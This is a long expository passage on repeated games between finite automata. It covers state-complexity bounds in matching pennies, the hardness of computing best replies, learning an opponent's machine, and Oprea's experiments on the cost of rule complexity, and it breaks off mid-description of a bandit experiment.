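Each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). Player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 1 if they differ. If both choose by tossing a fair coin, each averages 0 and neither can do better by changing, so 0 is the value of the one-round game. If player 1 had to show first, player 2 would match every time and player 1 would get −1.

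In the repeated version, player 1's machine has at most n states and player 2's has at most m, where m is larger. Payoffs are long-run averages unless the game has a fixed length.

### How to beat an unknown machine

Player 2 doesn't need a larger machine if she knows player 1's machine, because the copying machine described earlier has the same number of states and matches player 1's in every round. Player 1 therefore has to draw a machine at random before play begins. Kalai and Stanford's finding that both players' strategies are equally complex does not apply here because, as Ben-Porath points out, the players in their model cannot randomise, and zero-sum games usually have no equilibrium without randomisation.

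Even a random draw fails if player 2 has enough states to work out which machine player 1 drew. Suppose player 1 has one state, and so always shows heads or always shows tails. A two-state machine that starts with heads and then copies player 1's last action wins every round from round 2 at the latest. But if player 1 has two states, the copier can lose every round, because a machine that starts with tails and alternates always shows the opposite of what the copier shows.

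Ben-Porath gives a method that works for any n. Player 2 lists all of player 1's possible machines, assumes player 1 has the first one, and plays a best reply to it. If player 1 makes a move that this machine would not have made, player 2 goes on to the next machine that fits the play so far. The list is finite, so player 2 eventually stops making wrong guesses. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, calculates that this method needs at most n²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ states in matching pennies, or about 10²⁵ against ten-state machines.

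### Why a moderately larger machine gains almost nothing

Ben-Porath's main theorem, published in 1993, covers much smaller advantages in any two-player zero-sum game. If m grows more slowly than exponentially in n, so that (log m)/n goes to zero, player 1's payoff approaches the one-round value as n grows. Even if player 2 has n¹⁰⁰ states, the benefit of the extra states shrinks to zero as n grows.

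For matching pennies, the proof uses a very simple strategy. Before the game, player 1 tosses a coin n times, and then repeats the resulting sequence forever. This takes n states, and player 1 never has to look at what player 2 does. It seems that player 2 could learn the sequence by watching it once, but player 2's machine has too few states to record it:

1. Take any one state of player 2's machine. From that state, each of the next n actions matches player 1's with probability 1/2, whatever has happened so far. The probability that player 2 averages more than ε over those n rounds is at most e^(−ε²n/2).
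2. The machine has m states, so the probability that player 2 does this well from any of them is at most m × e^(−ε²n/2).
3. Whenever player 1's sequence starts again, player 2's machine is in one of its m states. If none of them does well against this sequence, player 2 never averages more than ε over a repetition, however long the game goes on.

If m grows more slowly than exponentially, the probability in step 2 goes to zero.

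For example, suppose player 1 has 1,000 states and player 2 has a million. The probability that player 2 can match more than 60% of player 1's actions is at most about 0.2%. If player 1 has 10,000 states and player 2 has 10¹⁸, the probability of matching more than 55% is at most about 0.02%.

Player 1 has to randomise because player 2 could store any one sequence of n actions. Neyman shows that player 1 doesn't have to randomise if its machine is sufficiently larger than player 2's. If m log m is much smaller than n, some fixed sequence of n actions guarantees player 1 an average payoff close to 0, even if player 2 knows the sequence.

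A charge per state has a similar effect to Ben-Porath's caps. Baskov (2019), in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata*, proves that as the charge goes to zero, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. This may be because a lower charge makes it easier for player 1 to use a sequence too long for player 2 to store. With a charge of one millionth per state, for example, neither player would use more than about two million states, because payoffs range only from −1 to 1. Using 1,000 states would reduce player 1's payoff by only 0.001 and, by the numbers above, would be enough to keep player 2's average to about 0.2.

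### What exponentially many states can do

Player 2 can win almost every round with far fewer states than Ben-Porath's list requires, because most of the information about player 1's machine is unnecessary. While player 2 keeps winning, player 2's action always matches player 1's, so the next state of player 1's machine depends only on its current state. Within n rounds, the machine therefore enters a cycle in which it loses every round, which Makarov calls a losing cycle.

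Neyman's 1997 survey builds a machine for player 2 that tries to guess this cycle. It consists of many blocks of n states:

- Each block contains a random guess at player 1's next n actions, and a random guess at where the cycle begins.
- While the guessed actions are right, player 2 wins and moves through the block. At the end, player 2 returns to the guessed start of the cycle and repeats the actions from there.
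- After a wrong guess, player 2 moves on to the next block.

Each block succeeds with probability at least 1/(n × 2ⁿ), which is 1 in 10,240 for a ten-state opponent. With 51,200 blocks, or 512,000 states, the probability that every block fails is less than 0.7%. If at least one block succeeds, player 1 eventually loses every round.

If player 1's machine has n states and player 2's has enough more, player 2 can hold player 1 to the payoff player 1 would get if forced to move first. In matching pennies, slightly more than 2ⁿ states are enough for large n. For a general zero-sum game, Neyman's condition replaces 2 with the number of actions available to player 1.

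Makarov shows that in matching pennies, for every n, player 2 has a single machine that is guaranteed to win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state opponent. Its size is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. The machine includes many copies of each guess, and Makarov proves that some ordering of the copies works against every such opponent. For ten-state opponents, the figures in the proof give fewer than a billion states, compared with 10²⁵ for the original list.

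No such machine can have many fewer than 2ⁿ states. If player 1 repeats a pattern of n actions that is not itself a shorter pattern repeated, player 2 needs a cycle of at least n states that plays the same pattern to keep winning. Cycles for different patterns cannot share a state, because each state has only one successor after a win. There are 99 such patterns of length ten, if patterns that differ only in where they start count as one, so player 2 needs at least 990 states.

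### Between the two regimes

Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)*, says that player 2 can effectively predict player 1 if player 2 can play a best reply in most rounds, whatever the payoffs of the game. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, show that this takes roughly aⁿ states, where a is the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer. In matching pennies, the threshold is roughly 2ⁿ. The value changes continuously at this threshold, so with about 1.999ⁿ states in matching pennies, player 2 wins slightly less than 1 per round.

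For smaller exponential advantages, the exact value is known only if player 1 ignores player 2's actions. Suppose player 2 has 2^(θn) states, with θ between 0 and 1. By Neyman's formula, player 2 can achieve any joint distribution of the two players' actions in which

H(player 1's action) + H(player 2's action) − H(both actions) ≤ θ,

where H is entropy in bits. The left-hand side measures how much each player's action reveals about the other's, so θ is in effect the number of bits that player 2 can know about player 1's next action. In matching pennies, player 1 does best to show heads and tails equally often. Solving the formula then gives these limits for large n:

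| Player 2's states | Rounds player 2 wins | Player 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(0.01n) | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2^(0.1n) | 68% | 0.37 |
| 2^(0.5n) | 89% | 0.78 |
| 2^(0.9n) | 99% | 0.97 |
| 2ⁿ | 100% | 1 |

If player 1 has 1,000 states, the second row means that player 2 needs roughly 10³⁰ states to win about two rounds in three.

A player 1 who can react to player 2 does at least as well as one who can't, so player 2 cannot get more than these amounts. Neyman and Spencer leave open whether reacting helps. In 1997 Neyman conjectured that the value approaches a limit for every θ except possibly one, and that it changes smoothly except perhaps for a jump at that point. Neyman and Spencer rule out a jump at the threshold for complete prediction, but the rest of the conjecture was still open when they wrote.

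### How many rounds prediction takes

Suppose player 2 has no limit on states and the game lasts T rounds. Player 2 can keep a list of every machine that fits the play so far and predict the action that most of them would take next. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the list. By the earlier count, the list starts with 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ machines, so player 2 makes at most n + 2n log₂ n mistakes. Against a ten-state machine, that is at most 76 mistakes for any T.

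An unlimited player therefore wins almost every round if T is much larger than n log n. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) studies a limited player against an unlimited one, and Neyman and Spencer credit it with the general result for zero-sum games. That result settled half of another conjecture Neyman made in 1997.

The other half is that player 1 still gets about the one-round value if T is much smaller than n log n. This is clear when T is no more than n, because player 1 can toss a coin for every round in advance and store all the results. For games somewhat longer than n rounds, the claim was still a conjecture in 2008. A proof would also settle Neyman's conjecture that a player with a fixed fraction of T states can get about the one-round value against an unlimited opponent.

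### The same question for bounded recall

Ehud Lehrer proved a parallel theorem in 1988 for players who remember only the most recent rounds. If player 1 recalls n rounds and player 2 recalls m, player 2 gains almost nothing for large n as long as m grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

In Neyman's proof, player 1 again repeats a random sequence, but the sequence can now be much longer than player 1's memory, because player 1 only has to recognise the current place in it from the last n actions. In a random sequence of 10,000 heads and tails, for example, the probability that any stretch of 40 actions occurs twice is only about 1 in 20,000, so player 1 can almost always play the whole sequence with a recall of 40 rounds. An opponent who recalls 140 rounds has at most a 0.3% chance of being able to match more than 60% of the actions, whereas one who recalls 10,000 rounds could copy the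 previous repetition.

Against an opponent with unlimited recall, player 1's payoff depends on the length of the game. Neyman shows that player 1 still gets about the one-round value if the number of rounds is below a certain exponential function of n. He conjectured that the unlimited player can predict player 1 in games longer than some larger exponential function of n. Neyman and Okada's result also proves this conjecture, because the number of states a strategy needs grows at most exponentially with its recall. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the value of long games, based on the players' recall and the number of rounds.

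### Using extra states to punish

These results also show how harshly players can punish each other in games that are not zero-sum. Ben-Porath finds that two players can reach the same payoffs as in the folk theorem if the larger machine is less than exponentially bigger than the smaller one. If the larger machine exceeds Neyman and Spencer's threshold, its owner can predict the other player's actions and punish more severely, while the other player can no longer punish by being unpredictable. The prisoner's dilemma isn't affected, because its harshest punishment is to defect in every round, which takes one state.

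With three players, a larger machine can help two players coordinate a punishment. In an example from Neyman, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 gets:

| Player 3's choice | Top, Left | Top, Right | Bottom, Left | Bottom, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Players 1 and 2 can't hold player 3 below 5 by randomising independently, but they can hold player 3 to 4 by switching unpredictably between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). They can do this without a private channel if player 1 repeats a long random sequence that player 2 memorises and follows. Player 3 sees the same sequence but can't use it without enough states to store it.

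Bavly and Peretz show that, under bounded recall, the extent of this coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' recall to the punished player's. In *The complexity of interacting automata*, Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2015) find that two coordinated m-state machines resemble, in some respects, a single machine with about m log m states.

### When it pays to be unable to adapt

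In matching pennies, having fewer states can only hurt a player. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, show that in other games a player can gain from a limit that the opponent doesn't have. In their model, the limited player uses a connected finite machine, which the opponent can move from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The opponent can use any strategy.

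Connectedness allows the opponent to experiment without doing permanent damage. If the opponent knows a limit on the machine's number of states, a finite series of experiments is enough to work out how the machine will respond from then on. The opponent can then play a best reply forever, and any payoff lost while experimenting doesn't affect the long-run average. This strategy is dominant, meaning it does at least as well as any other against every connected machine.

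Without connectedness, there may be no dominant strategy, because the right first move can depend on the opponent's machine. Grim defects forever if the other player defects in round 1. Another machine might cooperate forever if the other player defects in round 1 and defect forever otherwise.

Gilboa and Samet point out that the limited player can use the opponent's dominant strategy to "blackmail" them. Since the opponent will adapt to any machine, the limited player can choose one to which the best reply is a generous one. In the dilemma, this four-state machine, starting in t, is an example:

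| State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | D | g | t |
| g | C | t | p₁ |
| p₁ | D | p₂ | p₁ |
| p₂ | D | t | p₂ |

An opponent who always cooperates gets 0 and 3 in turn, an average of 1.5. Defecting in g earns 5, but the opponent then has to cooperate three times while the machine defects before it returns to g, which lowers the average to 1.25. Always defecting earns 1. The opponent therefore does best to cooperate in every round, and the limited player averages 4.

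The folk theorem allows both this lopsided outcome and its reverse, but in Gilboa and Samet's argument the limited player does better because only the opponent adapts. With more states, the limited player can demand an average closer to 4⅓, the level at which the opponent would do just as well by always defecting.

In a zero-sum game, the limited player cannot extract a generous reply. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player can hold the limited one to the payoff it would get if it had to move first, even if the limited player can choose any finite machine, connected or not.

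The limited player's advantage in the dilemma depends more on commitment than on having few states. The limited player chooses a machine once and cannot revise it if the opponent refuses to cooperate, while the opponent cannot commit to refusing. If the opponent could credibly promise to defect forever against any machine that left it too small a share, the limited player would have a reason to choose a fairer one. The dominant strategy does not account for this possibility, because it is best only once the machine is fixed.

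*Learning with Bounded Memory in Games* (Monte, 2014) separates limited memory from commitment. Monte observes that a player using a standard machine commits fully and credibly before play begins. In Monte's model, the player also has a fixed number of memory states, but must be willing to take the planned action on reaching each state.

In the game of chicken, a player committed to always defecting can force the opponent to cooperate, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. But a player who could reconsider when the opponent also defected would rather give in, and an opponent who expected this would have a reason to hold out. A poor memory alone doesn't stop a player from giving in.

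## How hard it is to choose the best machine

A player in the machine game follows a simple rule, but the theory assumes the player chose this rule by comparing all possible machines on payoff and size. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that this problem is in some sense "more complicated than that of finding an optimal strategy in the repeated game". The model therefore describes someone who finds it a burden to remember a few states but can solve a harder problem than the one facing the unlimited player of standard theory.

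Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, sharpen this objection. Every finite machine has a best reply that is also a finite machine, but there may be no finite machine that can find it. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot store the description of a much larger opponent. A Turing machine can always find the reply, so choosing a rule may take a more powerful kind of computer than following it.

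One defence of the assumption is that people may follow a rule out of habit, without having worked it out, but this does not explain why the habit should be a best reply. Natural selection could explain that, because successful rules can spread without anyone calculating, although only permanent defection is stable under the standard test described earlier. An organisation may also design the rule for someone else to follow, as employers do when they train sales staff in Hernández and Solan (2010). This defence applies better to firms, armies and software than to two neighbours.

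The remaining defence is that a player chooses a machine once but has to run it in every round. In a long game, a single calculation adds little effort per round, and under long-run averages it adds none. This defence could apply to any player, provided the calculation is short enough to finish.

### The best reply to a known machine

If the player knows the opponent's machine, the equation given earlier for the value V(q) of each of its states leads to a best reply without comparing every plan. This method is called dynamic programming. For tit-for-tat, which cooperates in state c and defects in state d, the values satisfy

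V(c) = max{3(1 − δ) + δV(c), 5(1 − δ) + δV(d)}

V(d) = max{δV(c), (1 − δ) + δV(d)}.

In each pair, the first expression is the payoff from cooperating and the second is the payoff from defecting. Some best reply always takes the same action in the same state, so there are only three candidates when the opponent starts in c:

- Always cooperate, for a payoff of 3.
- Always defect, for 5, 1, 1, 1, …, which is worth 5 − 4δ.
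- Defect in c and cooperate in d, for 5, 0, 5, 0, …, which is worth 5/(1 + δ).

Always defecting is better than alternating if (5 − 4δ)(1 + δ) > 5, which means δ < 1/4. Alternating is better than cooperating if 5 > 3(1 + δ), which means δ < 2/3. The player should therefore always defect if δ is below 1/4, alternate between D and C if it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperate if it is above 2/3.

| δ | Always defect | Alternate D and C | Always cooperate |
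|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **4.60** | 4.55 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | **3.33** | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.63 | **3** |

Cooperating with Grim is a best reply when δ is at least 1/2. Cooperating with tit-for-tat requires a higher δ because tit-for-tat resumes cooperation once the other player cooperates, so that player can defect again every second round. Checking only permanent defection would miss this. At δ = 0.6, always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 2.6, less than the 3 from cooperating, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns 3.125. Burkov and Chaib-draa note that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium only for some discount factors. With these payoffs, δ must be at least 2/3.

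The method also works for much larger machines. Against a machine with 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to assign an action to each state. The player can find the best payoff from each state with one round left, then two rounds left, and so on, without comparing all these assignments. Each extra round takes 200 short calculations, one for each action in each state. At δ = 0.9, everything after round 81 is worth less than 0.001, so about 16,000 calculations bring the player within 0.001 of the highest payoff.

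If payoffs are long-run averages, the player needs to find the cycle in the opponent's machine with the highest average payoff. Chen notes that the player need only consider reachable cycles that pass through no state twice. Tit-for-tat has three: staying in c, which averages 3, staying in d, which averages 1, and alternating between them, which averages 2.5. A patient player should therefore cooperate.

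### When the calculation becomes hard

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the machines. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether such a method exists (this is the P versus NP question), so "hard" below means that no efficient method exists unless these classes of problems turn out to be easier than most researchers expect.

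Gilboa's *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (1988) shows that finding a best reply takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is "difficult" otherwise. The dynamic programme that finds the reply has to track every combination of the opponents' states, and ten opponents with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combinations.

In a made-up example, each opponent repeats a fixed pattern of cooperation and defection. In every round, the player can bet that all of them will cooperate, winning 1 if they do and losing 1 if they don't, or stay out and get 0. Never betting is a best reply only if the opponents never all cooperate in the same round. Ten opponents with patterns of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 rounds need only 129 states in total, but their combined pattern takes about 6.5 billion rounds to repeat. Deciding whether the opponents ever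 all cooperate at once is NP-hard when there is no limit on how many there are.

*The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) considers a single opponent who draws a machine at random. The player knows the probabilities but not which machine was drawn, so needs one plan that does well on average against all the machines in the draw. Finding a best reply is then hard, and so is checking whether a given machine is one. Both problems take polynomial time if the number of machines in the draw is known in advance.

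The difficulty again comes from combinations of states. The player has to track which state each possible machine would be in by now, and twenty ten-state machines have up to 10²⁰ combinations. This makes it harder to defend equilibria based on random draws. In Hernández and Solan's construction, for example, each player must have found a best reply to a random draw among enormous machines. Theorists can prove that the reply is best because they designed the machines to make the proof possible, but a player would have to find it without knowing that design.

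In 1992 Christos Papadimitriou studied the problem of finding a best reply in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the player's own machine has a limited number of states. According to Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, he showed that an efficient way to check whether a machine is a best reply exists only if this limit is at least the number of states in the opponent's machine.

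With a cap that large, the player can use the copying machine described earlier. With a lower cap, the player must use one state for several of the opponent's states. The best action in one of those states may be wrong in another, so the player can no longer choose each action separately.

Having one fewer state can change a player's whole plan. For example, a player with only three states has to give up cooperation and defect forever against the four-state machine that opens with a display of punishment.

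Papadimitriou's result strengthens the original objection, because a tighter limit on memory can make it harder to choose a machine. A player who prefers smaller machines when payoffs are equal has a similar problem, since finding the smallest best reply also requires working out which states to merge. But the result describes how the difficulty grows, and small cases can still be easy. A player limited to two states can check all 64 machines by hand. With twenty states there are about 10⁵⁸ machines, so the defence that players choose only once is much weaker for large machines.

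If the opponent's transitions involve chance, a player who knows the machine may still not know which state it is in. Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, show that even approximating the best payoff over a limited number of rounds is then PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes every problem in NP. If only the opponent's actions are random, the player can still follow the machine's state and find the best cycle by dynamic programming.

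A best reply may not even exist. In a version of matching pennies from Fortnow and Whang, a player who shows tails for k rounds and then heads forever gets an expected average payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Raising k always increases this average, but a player who shows tails forever gets −1.

Finding a best reply can also be hard if the opponent is computationally more powerful than a finite machine. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* shows that the problem is NP-complete if the opponent's strategy runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds.

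### Learning the machine during play

A player who does not know the opponent's machine has to infer it from the opponent's actions. But tit-for-tat, Grim and a machine that always cooperates all cooperate as long as the player does, so the player can distinguish them only by defecting. If the opponent is one of these three and cooperates in the next round, it is the machine that always cooperates. If it defects, the player can cooperate once and watch the following round, in which tit-for-tat will cooperate and Grim will defect.

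A player who defects once to find out which machine the opponent is using loses only 1 point in total against tit-for-tat, getting 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3. Against Grim, the same test lowers the player's long-run average from 3 to at most 1, and the player cannot undo the damage after identifying the machine.

Suppose the opponent's machine is one that always cooperates, with probability p, or Grim, with probability 1 − p, and that δ = 0.9. A player who defects forever gets 5 against the first machine and 1.4 against Grim, for an expected payoff of 5p + 1.4(1 − p). Cooperating forever gets 3, so defecting is better only if p is above 4/9. If p is lower, the player should keep cooperating, and will therefore never find out which machine the opponent has.

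Fortnow and Whang call strategies like Grim "vengeful" because they can punish a player forever for an early action. Gilboa and Samet exclude such machines by considering only connected ones. Fortnow and Whang instead allow a grace period, in which the player can experiment. They call a strategy eventually optimal if, after some finite number of rounds, it does at least as well as every other strategy that made the same moves up to that point. They prove that a Turing machine can compute a single strategy that is eventually optimal against every finite machine.

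That strategy first tries to move the opponent's machine into a group of states that the machine can never leave, and then learns how to play against it there. Against Grim, the strategy triggers the punishment and then defects forever, for an average payoff of 1. It never recovers the payoff lost by triggering the punishment, but it still counts as eventually optimal because the definition allows a grace period and then compares the strategy only with others that have already defected.

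Learning can take a very long time even if the player can undo every mistake. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until the player enters a password, a particular sequence of C's and D's. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, and goes back to waiting for the password if the player cooperates. A player who knows the machine can enter the password immediately and get 5 in every round after that, while one who has to search for the password gets at most 1 per round during the search. A machine with n states can have a password of n − 1 actions, and for any way of searching there is a password that the player will not find in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is more than a million rounds for a machine with 21 states.

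In matching pennies, by contrast, Fortnow and Whang give a strategy that learns to beat any finite machine in a polynomial number of rounds, with a polynomial amount of calculation. The opponent cannot withhold a reward there, because the player can win any round by predicting one action. The player therefore needs to learn only enough to win repeatedly:

1. The player plays a fixed test sequence and uses the opponent's responses to guess which state its machine is in.
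2. For each response, the player builds up a list of actions that have won from that point.
3. If a listed action loses, the same response must have come from two different states. The player makes the test sequence longer so that it separates them, and starts the lists again.
4. Once a list is long enough, it contains a repeating cycle of wins, and the player repeats that cycle forever.

Against a ten-state machine, the player has to lengthen the test sequence at most 45 times, once for each pair of states. The prediction method described earlier also makes few mistakes, but the player has to keep a list of every machine that fits the play so far.

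Freund and colleagues extend efficient learning to every game, and to machines with random actions, if random play would soon reach every state of the machine from any starting point. Grim fails this condition because it never leaves its punishing state. The password machine fails it because random play takes too much time to find a long password.

Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) show in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* that a machine may be hard to learn even if it offers the player a reasonable agreement. Half of its states form a cycle that gives both players the agreed payoffs. If the player departs from the cycle, the machine moves to the other half, which the player can leave only by entering a random password. If the machine has 40 states, a player who guesses each action has about a one in a million chance of completing the cycle without a mistake, and after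 a mistake may need about a million rounds to find the password.

Mor and colleagues consider only the simplest machine for each agreement. Such a machine has one agreed cycle and one chain of punishing states, with states of the same kind grouped together. There are fewer than 24Q³ of these machines with Q states, or fewer than 24,000 with ten states, so a player can learn in polynomial time which one the opponent has. A player who wants a stranger to cooperate has good reason to choose one of these machines, because the threat of punishment only deters an opponent who knows about it.

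### Finding an equilibrium instead

Choosing both players' machines together can be easier than finding a reply to an existing one. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to efficiently construct a pair of finite-state equilibrium strategies for two-player games with long-run average payoffs. Repetition made the task easier, since the difficulty of finding an equilibrium of a two-player game played only once was then a well-known open problem.

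The folk theorem helps because its proof shows how to construct a pair of machines that follow an agreed cycle and punish any departure from it, so nobody has to compare them with every other pair.

Burkov and Chaib-draa point out that this method does not cover discounted payoffs. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2009) shows that, once there are three or more players moving at the same time, no method can efficiently approximate equilibria to any desired accuracy unless P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding an equilibrium of a one-round game, and nobody knows an efficient method for all of them. If the players take turns, the same paper gives an efficient approximation for any number of players.

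Littman and Stone's method also ignores the cost of states, and that cost would lead two Grim players to drop their threats. A repeated game usually has many equilibria, so two players who each calculated one separately could choose machines that do not form an equilibrium together. The method is most useful to a designer who controls both machines, or to players who have already agreed on how to choose among the equilibria.

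## Do people find rules with more states costly?

In 1986, Rubinstein attached a cost to each state, but for decades few economists checked whether people find extra states costly. One way to check is to have people follow a rule, then ask how much they would give up to avoid following it again.

### The price of a state

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) asked 275 people to follow rules that specified which letter to type as other letters appeared on a screen. Most of the participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One rule was to type x until b appeared, then type y until a appeared, and then start again. This is tit-for-tat if x and y stand for the player's cooperation and defection, and a and b for the opponent's. The computer chose between a and b at random, so there was no real opponent.

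Each subject carried out 14 rules with two to four states, typing 20 letters for each. The computer then picked one of the 14 at random and paid $4 if the subject had made no mistakes in it.

Next, subjects put a price on each rule. They could type the same letter repeatedly for $2, or carry out the harder rule for more. They named the lowest payment they would accept for the harder rule, and the computer drew the actual payment at random from between $2 and $6. A subject who named $2.90 got the harder rule only if the draw was at least $2.90, and was then paid the amount drawn. Since the draw set the payment, subjects had no reason to exaggerate, and Oprea could treat the extra $0.90 as the cost of the harder rule to that subject. Subjects knew they would have to carry out their assigned rule ten times.

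The table shows five of the rules. Transitions include those from a state to itself, as before.

| Rule | States | Transitions | Average cost | Average time for 20 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim: x until b, then y forever | 2 | 3 | $0.69 | 15 seconds |
| Tit-for-tat: x until b, y until a, start again | 2 | 4 | $1.00 | 57 seconds |
| x until the third b, y until a, start again | 4 | 8 | $1.23 | 49 seconds |
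| x until a, y until b, x until b, y until a, start again | 4 | 8 | $1.73 | 74 seconds |
| x until b, y until a, x until b, y until a, start again | 4 | 8 | $1.79 | 73 seconds |

Across all 14 rules, an extra state raised the cost by about $0.24, a fifth of the average cost. Each transition beyond the one that every state must have added about $0.12. Subjects expected to type 200 letters under the rule they got, so each extra state cost them a little over a tenth of a cent per letter.

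Grim and tit-for-tat have the same number of states, but subjects disliked tit-for-tat more. Tit-for-tat's extra transition accounts for about $0.12 of the difference. Most of the rest comes from Grim's absorbing state. Once b has appeared, the subject can type y for the remaining letters without looking at the screen. Oprea estimates that an absorbing state lowers the cost of a rule by about $0.20, nearly as much as removing a state. Each additional state also adds only about $0.10 to the cost of a rule with an absorbing state.

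Fear of making mistakes and losing the payment doesn't seem to explain much of the extra money subjects asked for. The median subject made only one mistake in 14 rules, and the estimates hardly change if Oprea uses only the subjects who made very few mistakes.

Subjects differed widely in how they priced the rules. About 17% named the same price for every rule, usually because they never moved the slider. Of the others, almost 90% tended to name higher prices for rules with more states, and about two-thirds did so for rules with more transitions. But the number of states explains only about a quarter of the variation in an individual's prices. Subjects who did worse on a set of cognitive tests tended to find the rules more costly.

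Practice also lowers the price people put on following a rule. Some subjects carried out one of the last two rules in the table ten times and then priced it again. Among those who had made almost no mistakes at the start, the price fell by an average of $0.48, as much as removing two states. When Oprea changed the letters but kept the rule's structure, the price fell by only $0.25. A model with a fixed cost per state therefore probably overstates the burden on someone who has followed the same rule for years.

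### Redundant states and counting

The last rule in the table is tit-for-tat written out twice. A two-state machine can carry it out, so its state complexity is two. But subjects found it $0.79 more costly than the short version, and about as costly as a rule that needs four states. Evidently they either did not notice that half the instructions were unnecessary or did not act on it.

Theorists measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that implements it, but Oprea's subjects paid to avoid the rule as he had worded it. If people also describe their own plans to themselves in a roundabout way, this measure will understate how hard they find those plans to follow.

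The rule of switching after the third b shows the opposite error. A finite machine needs three states to keep track of the b's and a fourth for typing y, while a person can count to three. Subjects found this rule about $0.49 less costly than other features of its machine would predict, which is almost exactly the cost of two states. Oprea points out that a pushdown automaton, the machine with a stack of symbols mentioned earlier, needs only two states for this rule because it can count with the stack. The result supports the earlier objection that a player who forgives many defections needs a tally, not a separate state for each one. However, the experiment only tested counting up to three, so it is not clear how costly people would find counting to 98.

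Oprea also varied what subjects could see. One group of 110 saw all the letters so far, while another group of 111 saw only the latest ones. Both found the rules about equally costly. A third group of 54 saw all 20 letters in advance and had to work out the correct last response in their heads. They found the rules about $0.30 more costly than the first group did, a difference larger than the cost of an added state. So the burden seems to come less from remembering events than from working out what they imply for the next move.

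None of these experiments measures the cost of an idle state, meaning one that is never entered. The letters were random, so subjects nearly always had to use the whole rule. A subject following Grim, for example, had less than one chance in 500,000 of never needing to type y. In Rubinstein's model, the effect of the cost on Grim depends entirely on how much an idle state adds to it. Oprea suggests that subjects may dislike complex rules partly because understanding them at the start takes effort. Idle states would require that effort too, but the experiment does not separate it from the effort of following the rule.

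Other measures of complexity would give idle states very little weight. In *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, Gabaix and Graeber (2024) propose a general measure that weights each component of a problem in proportion to its importance for the best action. They do not apply it to machines, but by the same principle, a punishment that a player expects never to use would add almost nothing to a plan's complexity.

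### Choosing a rule with and without help

People may dislike extra states, but not enough to change what they do. Banovetz and Oprea (2022) tested this in *Complexity and Procedural Choice* by letting people choose their own rules in a two-armed bandit task, where a player repeatedly chooses between two options and has to discover their payoffs.

In each round, the player picks one of two arms. Whichever arm they pick first gives 65 points every time. The other gives 0, 65 or 100 points, with each amount equally likely at the start of the game and then fixed until it ends. After every round, the game has a 10% chance of ending.

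The best plan is to try the other arm in round 2. It pays 55 points on average, 10 fewer than the first arm. The player can then use whichever arm is better, which pays about 76.7 on average, or 11.7 more than the first arm. Over the nine further rounds the player can expect, that adds up to an average gain of about 105 points, far more than the 10 lost in round 2.

This four-state machine carries out the plan. The player picks s₁ or s₂ at random as the starting state.

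| State | Arm | Next state after 0 | Next state after 65 | Next state after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | – | k₂ | – |
| s₂ | 2 | – | k₁ | – |
| k₁ | 1 | k₂ | k₁ | k₁ |
| k₂ | 2 | k₁ | k₂ | k₂ |

A player who starts in s₁ gets 65 from arm 1 and moves to k₂ to try arm 2. If arm 2 pays 65 or 100, the player stays with it. If it pays 0, the player moves to k₁ and uses arm 1 from then on.

A player can save a state for nothing by starting every game with the same arm. With arm 1 always first, for example, s₂ is unnecessary. Saving more states reduces the player's score:

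| Rule | States | Expected points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, first arm chosen at random | 4 | 736 |
| Best plan, always starting with the same arm | 3 | 736 |
| From the first arm, try the other with probability 0.19 each round; leave it only if it pays 0 | 2 | 692 |
| Choose an arm at random and stay with it | 2 | 650 |
| Choose the same arm in every round of every game | 1 | 650 |
| Choose at random in every round | 1 | 605 |

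The player in the third row saves a state by forgetting whether they have already tried the other arm. If that arm pays 0, they go back to the first arm but will eventually try the bad one again.

Banovetz and Oprea recruited 60 people online to play 20 games without help. Another 60 played the same games with a screen that showed what each arm paid once they had tried it, and a question mark until then. The letters for choosing the arms changed every round, so subjects could not keep track by leaving a finger on a key.

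Without help, fewer than half of the subjects played optimally in a typical game. With help, most did. To see which rules people were using, Banovetz and Oprea looked at how often each subject switched arms in different situations during the last ten games:

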